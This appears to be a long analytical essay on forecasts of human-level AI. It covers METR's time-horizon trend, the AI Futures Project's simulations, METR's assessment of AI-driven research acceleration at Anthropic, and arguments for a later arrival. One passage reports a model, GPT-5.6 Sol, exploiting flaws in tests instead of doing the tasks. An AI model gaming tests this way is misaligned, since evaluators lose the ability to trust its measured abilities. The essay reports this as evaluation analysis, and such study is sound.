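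The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR had no usable human timings for 29% of them and relied on an expert's estimate instead. It found that one in five of these estimates is probably wrong by more than a factor of four. The lengths of the longest tasks are the most likely to be overestimated, because a task can rank among the longest by mistake. METR's rough correction would lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

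Cheating can affect the measured time horizon even more. In June METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited flaws in the tests instead of doing some of the tasks. Metavert reports that the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust.

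Still, these problems affect a forecast less than they affect the individual horizons. Every model is tested on the same tasks, so if METR has overestimated how long the tasks take, it has overestimated all the horizons by a similar factor, and the doubling time stays about the same. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with uncertain task lengths. Individual horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. Even if every horizon were ten times too long, the forecast dates would slip by only 3.3 doublings, or 13 to 23 months.

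This defence fails if the error depends on the length of the task. Nguyen and Fithian found one such case, in which two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Difficulty rises more steadily above 30 minutes, but it is unknown whether this continues for tasks that last weeks or months, which is the range a forecast of human-level AI depends on.

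### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a program that checks the answer, while most office work has neither. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the situation changes during the work. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they were improving at about the same rate on more and less messy tasks.

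The people METR timed were also new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues had outside contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it. The AI's success rates matched those expected from the contractors' times. At that ratio, an eight-hour horizon covers work that would take an experienced employee half an hour to an hour and a half.

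METR accepts most of this. It compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours, and it says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI could automate all jobs. Its November tests included work that depends on judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of those tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Epoch AI had a similar result when it tried six models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

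Naam thinks the gap is large enough to discredit the extrapolations. He compares the 26.7-hour figure with data on how OpenAI's and Google's own staff use AI, and finds it 133 times OpenAI's 80% horizon and 177 times Google's, which puts the real horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes. Comparing at 80% is harsh, though, because if more than a fifth of the jobs that employees hand over are impossible or badly explained, no model can reach 80%, however short the jobs are.

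If the only difference were that real work is 133 times harder, the forecasts would be about seven doublings, or two to four years, too early. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicts. If that continues, the forecasts' error will keep growing, and adding a fixed delay will not correct it. The data cover only five months at one company, and Anthropic has not released comparable figures, but this is the most direct evidence so far against applying METR's doubling time to ordinary work.

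### From a time horizon to human-level AI

According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project built its first model of AI progress around time horizons and called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Getting a date from it requires choosing which horizon counts as human-level, and there is no agreed answer. Kwa and colleagues chose one month of work, or 167 hours, and expected AI to complete tasks of that length with 50% success between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Extending the trend from the twelve-hour horizon of February 2026 instead gives mid-2027 to spring 2028.

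Requiring 80% success, or longer tasks, moves the date again. These dates start from the 3.1 hours of April 2026:

| 80% time horizon | Doublings needed | At 4 months each | At 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week (40 hours) | 3.7 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 |
| One month (167 hours) | 5.8 | Early 2028 | Mid-2029 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 9.3 | Mid-2029 | Late 2031 |

All of these dates are for software. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but from very different starting points, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If AI's horizon in some office job were a thousandth of its horizon in programming, it would need ten more doublings than programming to reach one month, which would move that mark from 2028 or 2029 to between 2031 and 2035. So a person can accept METR's trend and still not expect AGI,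 as the expert panel defines it, until well into the 2030s.

The trend may not stay exponential. METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that reaches infinity in finite time. One reason to expect the trend to bend upward eventually is that people can work on a problem for years, and an AI with all their skills might have no finite horizon. AI is also speeding up the research that improves it. METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the baseline is March 2024 to October 2025, when horizons were already growing faster than before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative,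 so outsiders can't check the finding properly.

The main argument that progress will slow is that companies cannot keep increasing their spending on reinforcement learning so quickly. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed partly to this spending, which has risen rapidly from a low level. Once it takes up a large share of companies' computing budgets, it can grow only as fast as those budgets do. The post forecast that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 for this reason, and METR's November results show no sign of a slowdown yet.

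## Models of AI research done by AI

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated when "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI with as large an effect as the Industrial Revolution. She based her estimates of the computation needed to train it on biology. A human brain performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second and takes about a billion seconds to mature, which makes 10^24 operations. Evolution took perhaps 10^41, counting every nervous system that led to ours. Cotra put most weight on values in between, assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two or three years, and projected chip prices and spending forward. Her median was about 2050, which she moved to about 2040 two years later. These "biological anchors" are now mainly of historical interest. The range is very wide, and GPT-4 used about twenty times the lowest figure without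 being transformative. Cotra also assumed that algorithms would improve at a steady rate however good AI became, an assumption newer models drop because AI now does some of the research.

### From a scenario to a simulation

*AI 2027* is the best-known forecast in which AI does AI research. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes the scenario. AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research substantially, and AI passes the human level around the middle of that year. By early 2028 it is superintelligent, meaning far beyond the best humans.

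A scenario like this makes the mechanism easy to follow but gives no probabilities. Kokotajlo's own median had already moved later, to 2028, by the time the scenario was published, and in August 2026 the group judged that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's speed.

The same group's AI Futures Model, from December 2025, turns the mechanism into a simulation. Its main inputs are projections of the leading company's compute and research staff, and estimates of how much AI helps now. The simulation then goes round a loop:

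1. AI takes over some of the coding, which adds to what the human programmers produce.
2. Coding labour and compute together determine how many experiments the company can run.
3. Research taste, human or artificial, determines how much the company learns from each experiment.
4. The lessons improve its algorithms.
5. Better algorithms and more training compute raise "effective compute", which sets how capable the next AI is.

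Effective compute combines the amount of compute a model uses and the efficiency of its algorithms in one number. In METR's example, a new model uses twice the compute and its algorithms need half as much for the same performance, so effective compute grows fourfold.

When AI does AI research, progress may speed up or slow down, because each improvement makes AI a better researcher but also uses up an idea that was relatively easy to find. Suppose every doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before. If a doubling makes research 50% faster, the next one takes a third longer. If it makes research three times as fast, the next one takes a third less time, and progress accelerates until something else runs short. This acceleration is called an intelligence explosion. "Recursive self-improvement" is a looser term. METR (2026) pointed out in July that some people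 use it for any feedback from AI's abilities to AI's improvement and others only for strong feedback, so they can agree on all the facts and still disagree about whether it has begun.

Each forecaster enters a range of values for the uncertain parameters, and many runs of the simulation give a spread of dates. Some parameters are very hard to measure. Lifland's median guess, for instance, is that the best researcher's taste is worth four times a median researcher's. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, from August, the group also accounted for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from a better algorithm, which made the fastest explosions less likely.

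### Three ways to date the automated coder

The simulation needs a figure for how much effective compute an automated coder (AC) would take. The group first derived this from METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo originally required an 80% horizon of three years. In April 2026 he cut this to one year because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, and he shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to four. Along with new data from METR, these changes moved his median for AC from late 2029 to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

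Cutting the horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, so his impression of a single model moved the forecast about six months earlier at his new rate. The group looked for other methods partly because the right horizon is hard to choose.

Another method uses revenue to estimate how capable an automated coder would be. The leading AI company's annualised revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The forecaster guesses what a company would earn when it had just built an automated coder, then uses this trend to convert that revenue into a capability level. Revenue is easy to measure and reflects what customers find useful, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much compute the company uses to serve customers.

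Revenue growth is also hard to project. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year in early 2026. Some of that acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic was growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. The AI Futures Project assumes a current rate of five- to sevenfold a year and expects Anthropic's growth to slow.

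The group gives most weight to the last method, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Its great advantage is a clearer endpoint. An AI that makes programmers 20 or 30 times faster is close to one that can replace them, whereas nobody has a clear idea how much money AC would earn.

### From 2x to 20x

An uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference, so the part that AI contributes is the uplift minus one. The simple version of the model assumes that this part doubles at a fixed rate. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August were an uplift of 2x, a doubling time of five months and a target of 20x:

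- growth needed: (20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1) = 19 times
- doublings needed: log₂ 19 = 4.25
- time needed: 4.25 × 5 = 21 months, so about May 2028

The five-month figure partly reflects the views of Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who both thought the uplift was growing more slowly than Anthropic's staff surveys suggested. In those surveys, the uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, so AI's contribution (the amount above 1x) doubled every two months. The 4x figure came with Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Treating Mythos as if it had arrived on trend lengthens the doubling time to about 3.6 months.

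The target is also higher in the full simulation, at 32x in the median case. The table shows how these changes, and two much lower starting points, affect the date.

| Uplift in August 2026 | Target | Doublings needed | Doubling time | AC arrives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 20x | 4.25 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 20x | 4.25 | 3.6 months | November 2027 |
| 2x | 32x | 4.95 | 5 months | September 2028 |
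| 2x | 32x | 4.95 | 3.6 months | February 2028 |
| 1.2x | 20x | 6.6 | 5 months | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 20x | 8.9 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

The target matters least, since raising it by more than half adds only four months. The low starting points come from a METR trial that compared developers working with and without AI, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as something like a lower bound. METR (2026) thinks the trial now understates the speed-up, because many developers refused to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Timing people who run several AI agents at once was also unreliable.

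The doubling time is the main uncertainty. When METR (2026) surveyed AI users in the spring, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. The amount above 1, which is AI's contribution, therefore doubled about every seven months, and at that rate the multiplier would reach 20 in August 2028. But the same respondents expected a multiplier of only 2.5 by March 2027. That implies a doubling time of about 20 months, and the multiplier would take about seven years to reach 20. They were rating all their work rather than just coding, so the comparison is loose, but they clearly did not expect steady exponential growth.

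In August Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave him roughly the same date, even though he had guessed the parameters before calculating the results. This agreement is weaker support for the date than it seems, because all three estimates come from one forecaster and one simulation, and each extends a trend from the same few years of unusually fast growth.

### What AI companies report about themselves

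Anthropic publishes the most figures on how much of its work AI does. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. According to Infobae's report on the company's October securities filing, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level by the third quarter, and Claude wrote over 90% of the code in September.

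Other measures are closer to research. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The best result on a recurring test of making training code run faster rose from about three times the original speed in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. These numbers are unaudited, and Anthropic released them days after filing to go public.

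In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models. Mowshowitz reports that Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead most of the research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

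In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, twice the share in March. Their success rate varied widely by type of work. It was 79% for jobs that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% for those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.

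Estimating how much such figures speed up research requires an economic model. For Anthropic's eightfold increase in code, METR (2026) used a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in which output is a product of inputs raised to fixed powers. Under this formula, if researchers used to spend half their time coding, eight times as much code makes them 8^0.5, or 2.83, times as productive. Other standard formulas also gave more than 2x.

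The calculation assumes that each line of code is as valuable as it was before AI. By the same formula, the latest figure of 45 times as much code would give 6.7x, but it is hard to believe that researchers' productivity more than doubled in a quarter. More likely, code became so easy to produce that people started writing much more of it for less important purposes.

Surveys of staff avoid that problem but have others. In a May review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the sample size, framing and coarse questions of the staff survey on which the report relied. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

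### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to avoid these problems by measuring how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked on the question from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. The team worked from records and did not ask to try the unreleased models.

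The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. METR plotted each model's score against its date and compared the slopes before and after October 2025. For unreleased models, METR used the day most employees got access, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to a chart in the Chinese news report *前OpenAI研究员改口* (凤凰网, 2026). METR estimated the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one at 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

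That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how difficult the benchmark tasks are, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Counting models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggests this could be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

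Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. They also relied on evidence that Anthropic did not let them publish.

It is impossible to tell from the scores alone whether AI caused the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. It thought other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest. But another researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now, with AI's help, tried far more ideas. METR guessed that about 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

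AI mostly helped people rather than replacing them. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

The simplest alternative explanation is that progress jumped once with Mythos, a new and larger class of model, and then continued at the old rate. Anthropic's public models alone could support this, but the internal models count against it because their scores kept rising quickly afterwards. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. With so few models, the data may never distinguish this from a steady slope 1.9 times the old one. Progress has also sped up before for other reasons. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed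 it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, and that its most concrete tests were becoming unable to detect improvements. A private version of the report gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speedup, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of that version's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

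Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for the acceleration of AI progress. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, meeting it requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, with automation a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks Anthropic already has. METR's official position, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), is more cautious and concerns an earlier date. METR considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early warning threshold, and agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

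### The revision of 10 November

Five days after METR's report, the AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward. Lifland and colleagues first calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Simple arithmetic gives the same answer. Progress at 1.9 times the old rate is an increase of 0.9, and adding 80% of that increase to the old rate gives about 1.7.

They had not expected this. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7x or more in November 2026. By this measure, actual progress was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, which the same group had judged in August to be too fast. The August assessment combined many kinds of prediction, while the November one covers only the speed of research.

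Greenblatt had expected even less, a speed-up of 1.15x to 1.3x for the year, according to Mowshowitz. In a small 2025 survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow three times as fast as in 2018–2024 over some two-year period before 2029. The median estimate was 20% among eight AI forecasting experts and 8% among ten superforecasters. METR's new finding doesn't settle whether this will happen, since its baseline is more recent and it covers only one company.

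Lifland and colleagues then dated the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, in several ways:

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's self-reported speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
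| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Tom Davidson, which assumes that software progress alone can cause an explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method keeps the old simulation and discards every run that doesn't match METR's figure. If the model is basically right, this is a sensible way to learn from new evidence. But it discards more than 96% of Kokotajlo's runs, and the remaining runs happened to draw extreme parameter values. If the mismatch is caused by something the model leaves out, these runs match METR's figure by accident and their dates mean little. Lifland and colleagues looked for the model's mistake and reached no firm conclusion. They also found that the dates move later if the runs must match an estimated speed-up of 1.2x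 in May.

The straight-line extrapolation of research taste is more robust in one respect, because it assumes only that the recent pace will continue, not that AI will speed research up any further. Research taste is also becoming measurable. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts, at least on tasks with checkable answers.

All the authors now expect SAR in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. The authors made this big change within days, based on one report, and acknowledged that they had published quickly and might have made modelling errors. They also give a 35–65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which would match the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, arrives before 2028. In the same post, they called for a pause.

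### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra reached a similar conclusion with much less machinery. Her argument starts from the fact that researchers contribute only part of AI progress. The rest comes from more training compute, which AI assistance does not directly increase. For total progress to double, the part that comes from better algorithms must therefore more than double. If algorithms normally account for half of progress, they must improve three times as fast:

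0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2

If AI accounts for two-thirds of the acceleration, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three because both the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Improving algorithms takes researchers and experiments, and experiments need compute. Cotra assumes that labour and compute matter equally, so research output depends on the square root of each. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast then takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour speed-up has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. She therefore estimates a current labour speed-up of about 10x, with wide uncertainty in both directions.

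Cotra compares a speed-up of this kind to researchers living through ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from hiring ten times as many people, who would get in one another's way. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

If AI's improvement keeps raising the speed-up, she argues, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. The result depends on how much progress remains and how quickly the speed-up grows. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence is four years away at the old pace. At a constant 2x, it takes two years. If the pace starts at 2x and doubles after each year's worth of progress at the old pace, the four steps take six months, three months, six weeks and three weeks, a little under a year in total. If the pace rises by only 20% each time, they take about 19 months. Nobody knows how much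 progress remains, and one observed rise from 1x to 2x is weak evidence of how large the next rise will be.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote in a post that he agreed with many of METR's conclusions but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Brinsa, who quotes the post from the Associated Press, objects that setting up experiments faster does not shorten the training runs they depend on, and that a company can run many quick experiments without learning anything useful. Cotra already allows for the first problem by using a square root, though perhaps not by enough.

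### Do the numbers fit together?

Running Cotra's calculation backwards shows how fast progress should be for a given speed-up of researchers. The table does this for four published estimates. It assumes, as above, that algorithms account for between half and two-thirds of progress. It ignores the fact that easy ideas run out, which would lower the figures in the right-hand column.

| Estimate | Labour speed-up | Implied speed-up of progress |
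|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's private estimate, quoted in August | 1.7x | 1.15–1.2x |
| METR's conversion of Anthropic's code figures | 2.8x | 1.3–1.45x |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April | 4x | 1.5–1.7x |
| Anthropic's staff polls, October | 12x | 2.2–2.6x |

A 1.7x speed-up in labour implies roughly the 1.15x to 1.3x speed-up in progress that Greenblatt had predicted, so his two estimates are consistent. But they can't both be right if AI is really making progress 1.7 times as fast, because that would require speeding up labour at least four to six times. Either AI is helping researchers far more than careful outsiders believed, or METR has overestimated the acceleration or AI's part in it.

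The staff's own answers favour the first explanation, but they are poor evidence. The 12x comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which people voted with emoji, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Staff may also have meant something else by their answers. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a true 4x would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between having its AI and having every technical employee do everything, including thinking, writing and sitting in meetings, four times as fast. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely in the spring, and said he would radically shorten his forecasts if he came to believe it.

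Someone who finishes a report in an hour instead of four may honestly answer "4x" even if the report was hardly worth writing. METR's spring survey found this sort of gap, with a median speed-up of 3x but an increase of only 1.4x to 2x in the value of the work. A constant exaggeration has a limited effect on extrapolations. If staff always overstate AI's contribution by a factor of two, its doubling time stays the same, and the forecast is five months too early on Kokotajlo's numbers. A growing exaggeration would be a bigger problem, and it could arise if, for instance, people now hand over more work that they would never have done themselves.

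If experiments matter twice as much as labour, rather than equally, a 1.7x speed-up of progress requires researchers to work 9 to 14 times as fast. Anyone who thinks compute tightly limits research therefore has more reason to doubt METR's 80% figure, though accepting that figure gives some reason to think the limit is looser.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies intelligence explosions, thinks a shortage of compute for experiments and the months needed to train each model will slow AI progress but may not prevent an explosion, because better algorithms also let experiments and training runs need less compute. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

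### The evidence Anthropic withheld

The material that Anthropic removed includes METR's analysis of those bottlenecks, the estimates of algorithmic progress, several key intermediate measures and the evidence that training compute was not the cause. METR kept control of its conclusions and could disclose that something was missing, but it says that readers have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

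Anthropic's reason for withholding the details is that they could help other developers speed up. This is plausible, since a list of what made research faster would be valuable to a rival. It also means the public is likely to see less of the evidence for an acceleration as that evidence gets stronger.

Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR says that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. The process also gives some reasons for caution. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that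 it could lose future access to companies if it criticises redactions.

The forecasts depend on figures that readers cannot check. Using the all-developer figure of 1.4 instead of 1.9, and assuming AI caused half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the AI-caused speed-up would be 1.2x, which is within the range Greenblatt had expected. The straight-line extrapolation to 2027 relies only on the faster pace, so it would still hold if the estimate of AI's share were wrong, but not if the pace were wrong. The methods that use staff reports and automation shares don't depend on METR's estimate and still give dates between late 2027 and mid-2028, but their data also come from Anthropic.

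## Arguments for a later arrival

Even if AI is speeding up its own development as much as METR estimates, AGI could still come well after 2030. Companies could run short of power or ideas, or AI could continue to lack some ability that most jobs need. AI could also become very capable soon but change most workplaces slowly. Slow adoption would not delay AGI, because none of the seven definitions requires wide use, so a person can consistently expect AGI in 2028 and a largely unchanged economy in 2035.

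### Adoption may take decades

The best-known argument for slow change is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity, and they expect effects on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. They divide the path from research to economic effects into four stages: better models, products built on those models, early adoption, and, slowest of all, the reorganisation of work around the technology.

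Factory owners at first tried to replace their steam engines with electric generators and change nothing else, which did not work. The large gains took about 40 years, arriving after owners had reorganized whole factories around the assembly line and changed how they trained and hired workers. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk to machine-learning researchers, argued that the equivalent reorganization for AI had not really started, even in software. It may have to include institutions as well as companies. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026), in *Human life in a post-AGI world*, expects the lobbies, think tanks and charities around Washington to need rebuilding.

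Narayanan estimates that writing and debugging code was only about a third of a software engineer's work to begin with. The rest is deciding what to build, then testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and taking responsibility for it. If AI made coding instant and nothing else changed, the whole job would go only 1.5 times as fast.

Clinical trials can also delay AI's effects outside office work. They often take 10 to 15 years, so a drug that AI discovers in 2026 might reach patients between 2036 and 2041. Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel disagree about how much this delay matters. A quarter expect AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, and another quarter expect less than 10%.

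The panel's median expert also thought AI would assist with only 18% of US work hours in 2030. That may be too low even by the experts' own reasoning. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, they had seen a starting figure of 2%, and newer research puts it at about 4.1%. Growth from 2% to 18% is ninefold, and the same growth from 4.1% would give about 37%.

One reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI, unlike electricity, could plan its own adoption. An AI that matched top experts could redesign a company's procedures and write the software to connect itself to old systems, and new companies could organise themselves around it from the start. TED-AI, by definition, could take over 95% of remote jobs after three months' preparation, so anyone who expects it soon must think the technical part of adoption can be quick. But such an AI could not make a drug trial much shorter or a legislature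 vote sooner, so the estimate of decades seems most plausible for regulated and physical work. Narayanan limits the argument for slow adoption to a world without a sharp break, such as one caused by AI improving itself.

Narayanan also agrees that AGI is already here in one sense. He argues that today's models could eventually transform the economy even if they never improved, because the remaining barriers are outside the laboratory. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) had rejected this view a year earlier. He thinks large companies have changed little because it is hard to get humanlike work out of current models, not because their managers are stodgy. Narayanan's argument implies that even a much better model would speed up adoption only slightly, while Patel's implies that a model with the missing abilities could spread fast.

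### Learning on the job and reliability

Patel considers learning on the job the most important ability that AI models lack. A new employee improves for months by learning from mistakes and picking up how the company works. A model's weights stay the same while it works, so it starts every job from the same place unless someone gives it notes. In the video *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel gave even odds that AI could do taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager by 2028, and even odds that it could learn white-collar work as easily as people do by 2032.

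In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) added an argument based on how AI companies train their models. The companies rely on a supply chain of firms that build practice environments, where models learn to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. This effort would be wasted if the companies were close to AI that learns like a person, because that AI could learn Excel on the job. The argument has some force, but a company might also pay for Excel practice to earn money until such AI arrives. Patel calls himself only "moderately bearish" about the short term and "explosively bullish" about the long term.

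A reply in Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, treats the problem as one of engineering. If a model can read a well-organised record of past work and feedback before it starts, it may not need to change its weights. The writer expected this to feel like rapid adaptation by about 2027. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Mowshowitz made the more practical point that once he has worked out how to make AI do something, it is done. Both replies work best for knowledge that someone can write down, but experienced employees know a lot that nobody has written down.

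Unreliability is a separate weakness. Narayanan's team measured reliability on two benchmarks, using models released by three leading companies over about 24 months. Accuracy rose dramatically, while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time at the same 70% of tasks, in which case a company can safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail at any task three times in ten, which is much less useful. The team also checked whether agents coped with small changes in their environment, could tell when they had failed, and failed in ways that people could undo.

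Small error rates compound over long projects. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right and can't repair its mistakes will finish a 50-step job 61% of the time. To finish 90% of the time, it must get 99.8% of the steps right. Real agents do catch some of their mistakes, which is presumably one reason METR's time horizons have grown so quickly. But those horizons measure average success, so they can lengthen while agents stay just as erratic on tasks near their limit.

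In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, said AGI was about a decade away. Willison (2025) quotes him complaining that models have "so many cognitive deficits". When Karpathy was writing an unusual program, the models kept misunderstanding it because they remembered the typical ways of doing things. Claude now writes over 90% of Anthropic's code, which weakens this objection, but that figure doesn't measure how well Claude handles code unlike anything it has seen.

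The year's events bear most directly on the sceptics' argument about creativity. In July Narayanan thought AI was nowhere close to the great "Eureka moments" of human science, with perhaps a few exceptions in narrow areas of mathematics. In September OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is hard to count among those narrow exceptions.

Narayanan's underlying reason holds up better. He argues that AI is much stronger at tasks whose results someone can verify, and a computer can check a proof. In August, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had used AI to prove a related result about the Euler equations. Scientific American reported that a proof checker confirmed the result, but that Buckmaster found the AI's English explanation barely readable. The tests by METR and Epoch AI on their own staff's work also support Narayanan's argument, since models did badly where success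 depended on judgement.

### Chips, power, money and data

AI companies have improved their models partly by using far more compute each year. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel argues that this growth cannot continue beyond 2030 and that most progress after that will have to come from better algorithms.

The panel's electricity forecasts are consistent with this. The median expert expected AI's share of US electricity to rise about sevenfold by 2030, to 7%, and then only to 12% by 2040. Asked by the Forecasting Research Institute about hyperscale data centres, the very large ones that technology companies run, the median expert expected worldwide capacity to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 at the end of 2030, or about 17% a year. Compute can grow faster than that because chips become more efficient and AI can take over capacity from other uses, but neither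 can compensate for scarce power indefinitely.

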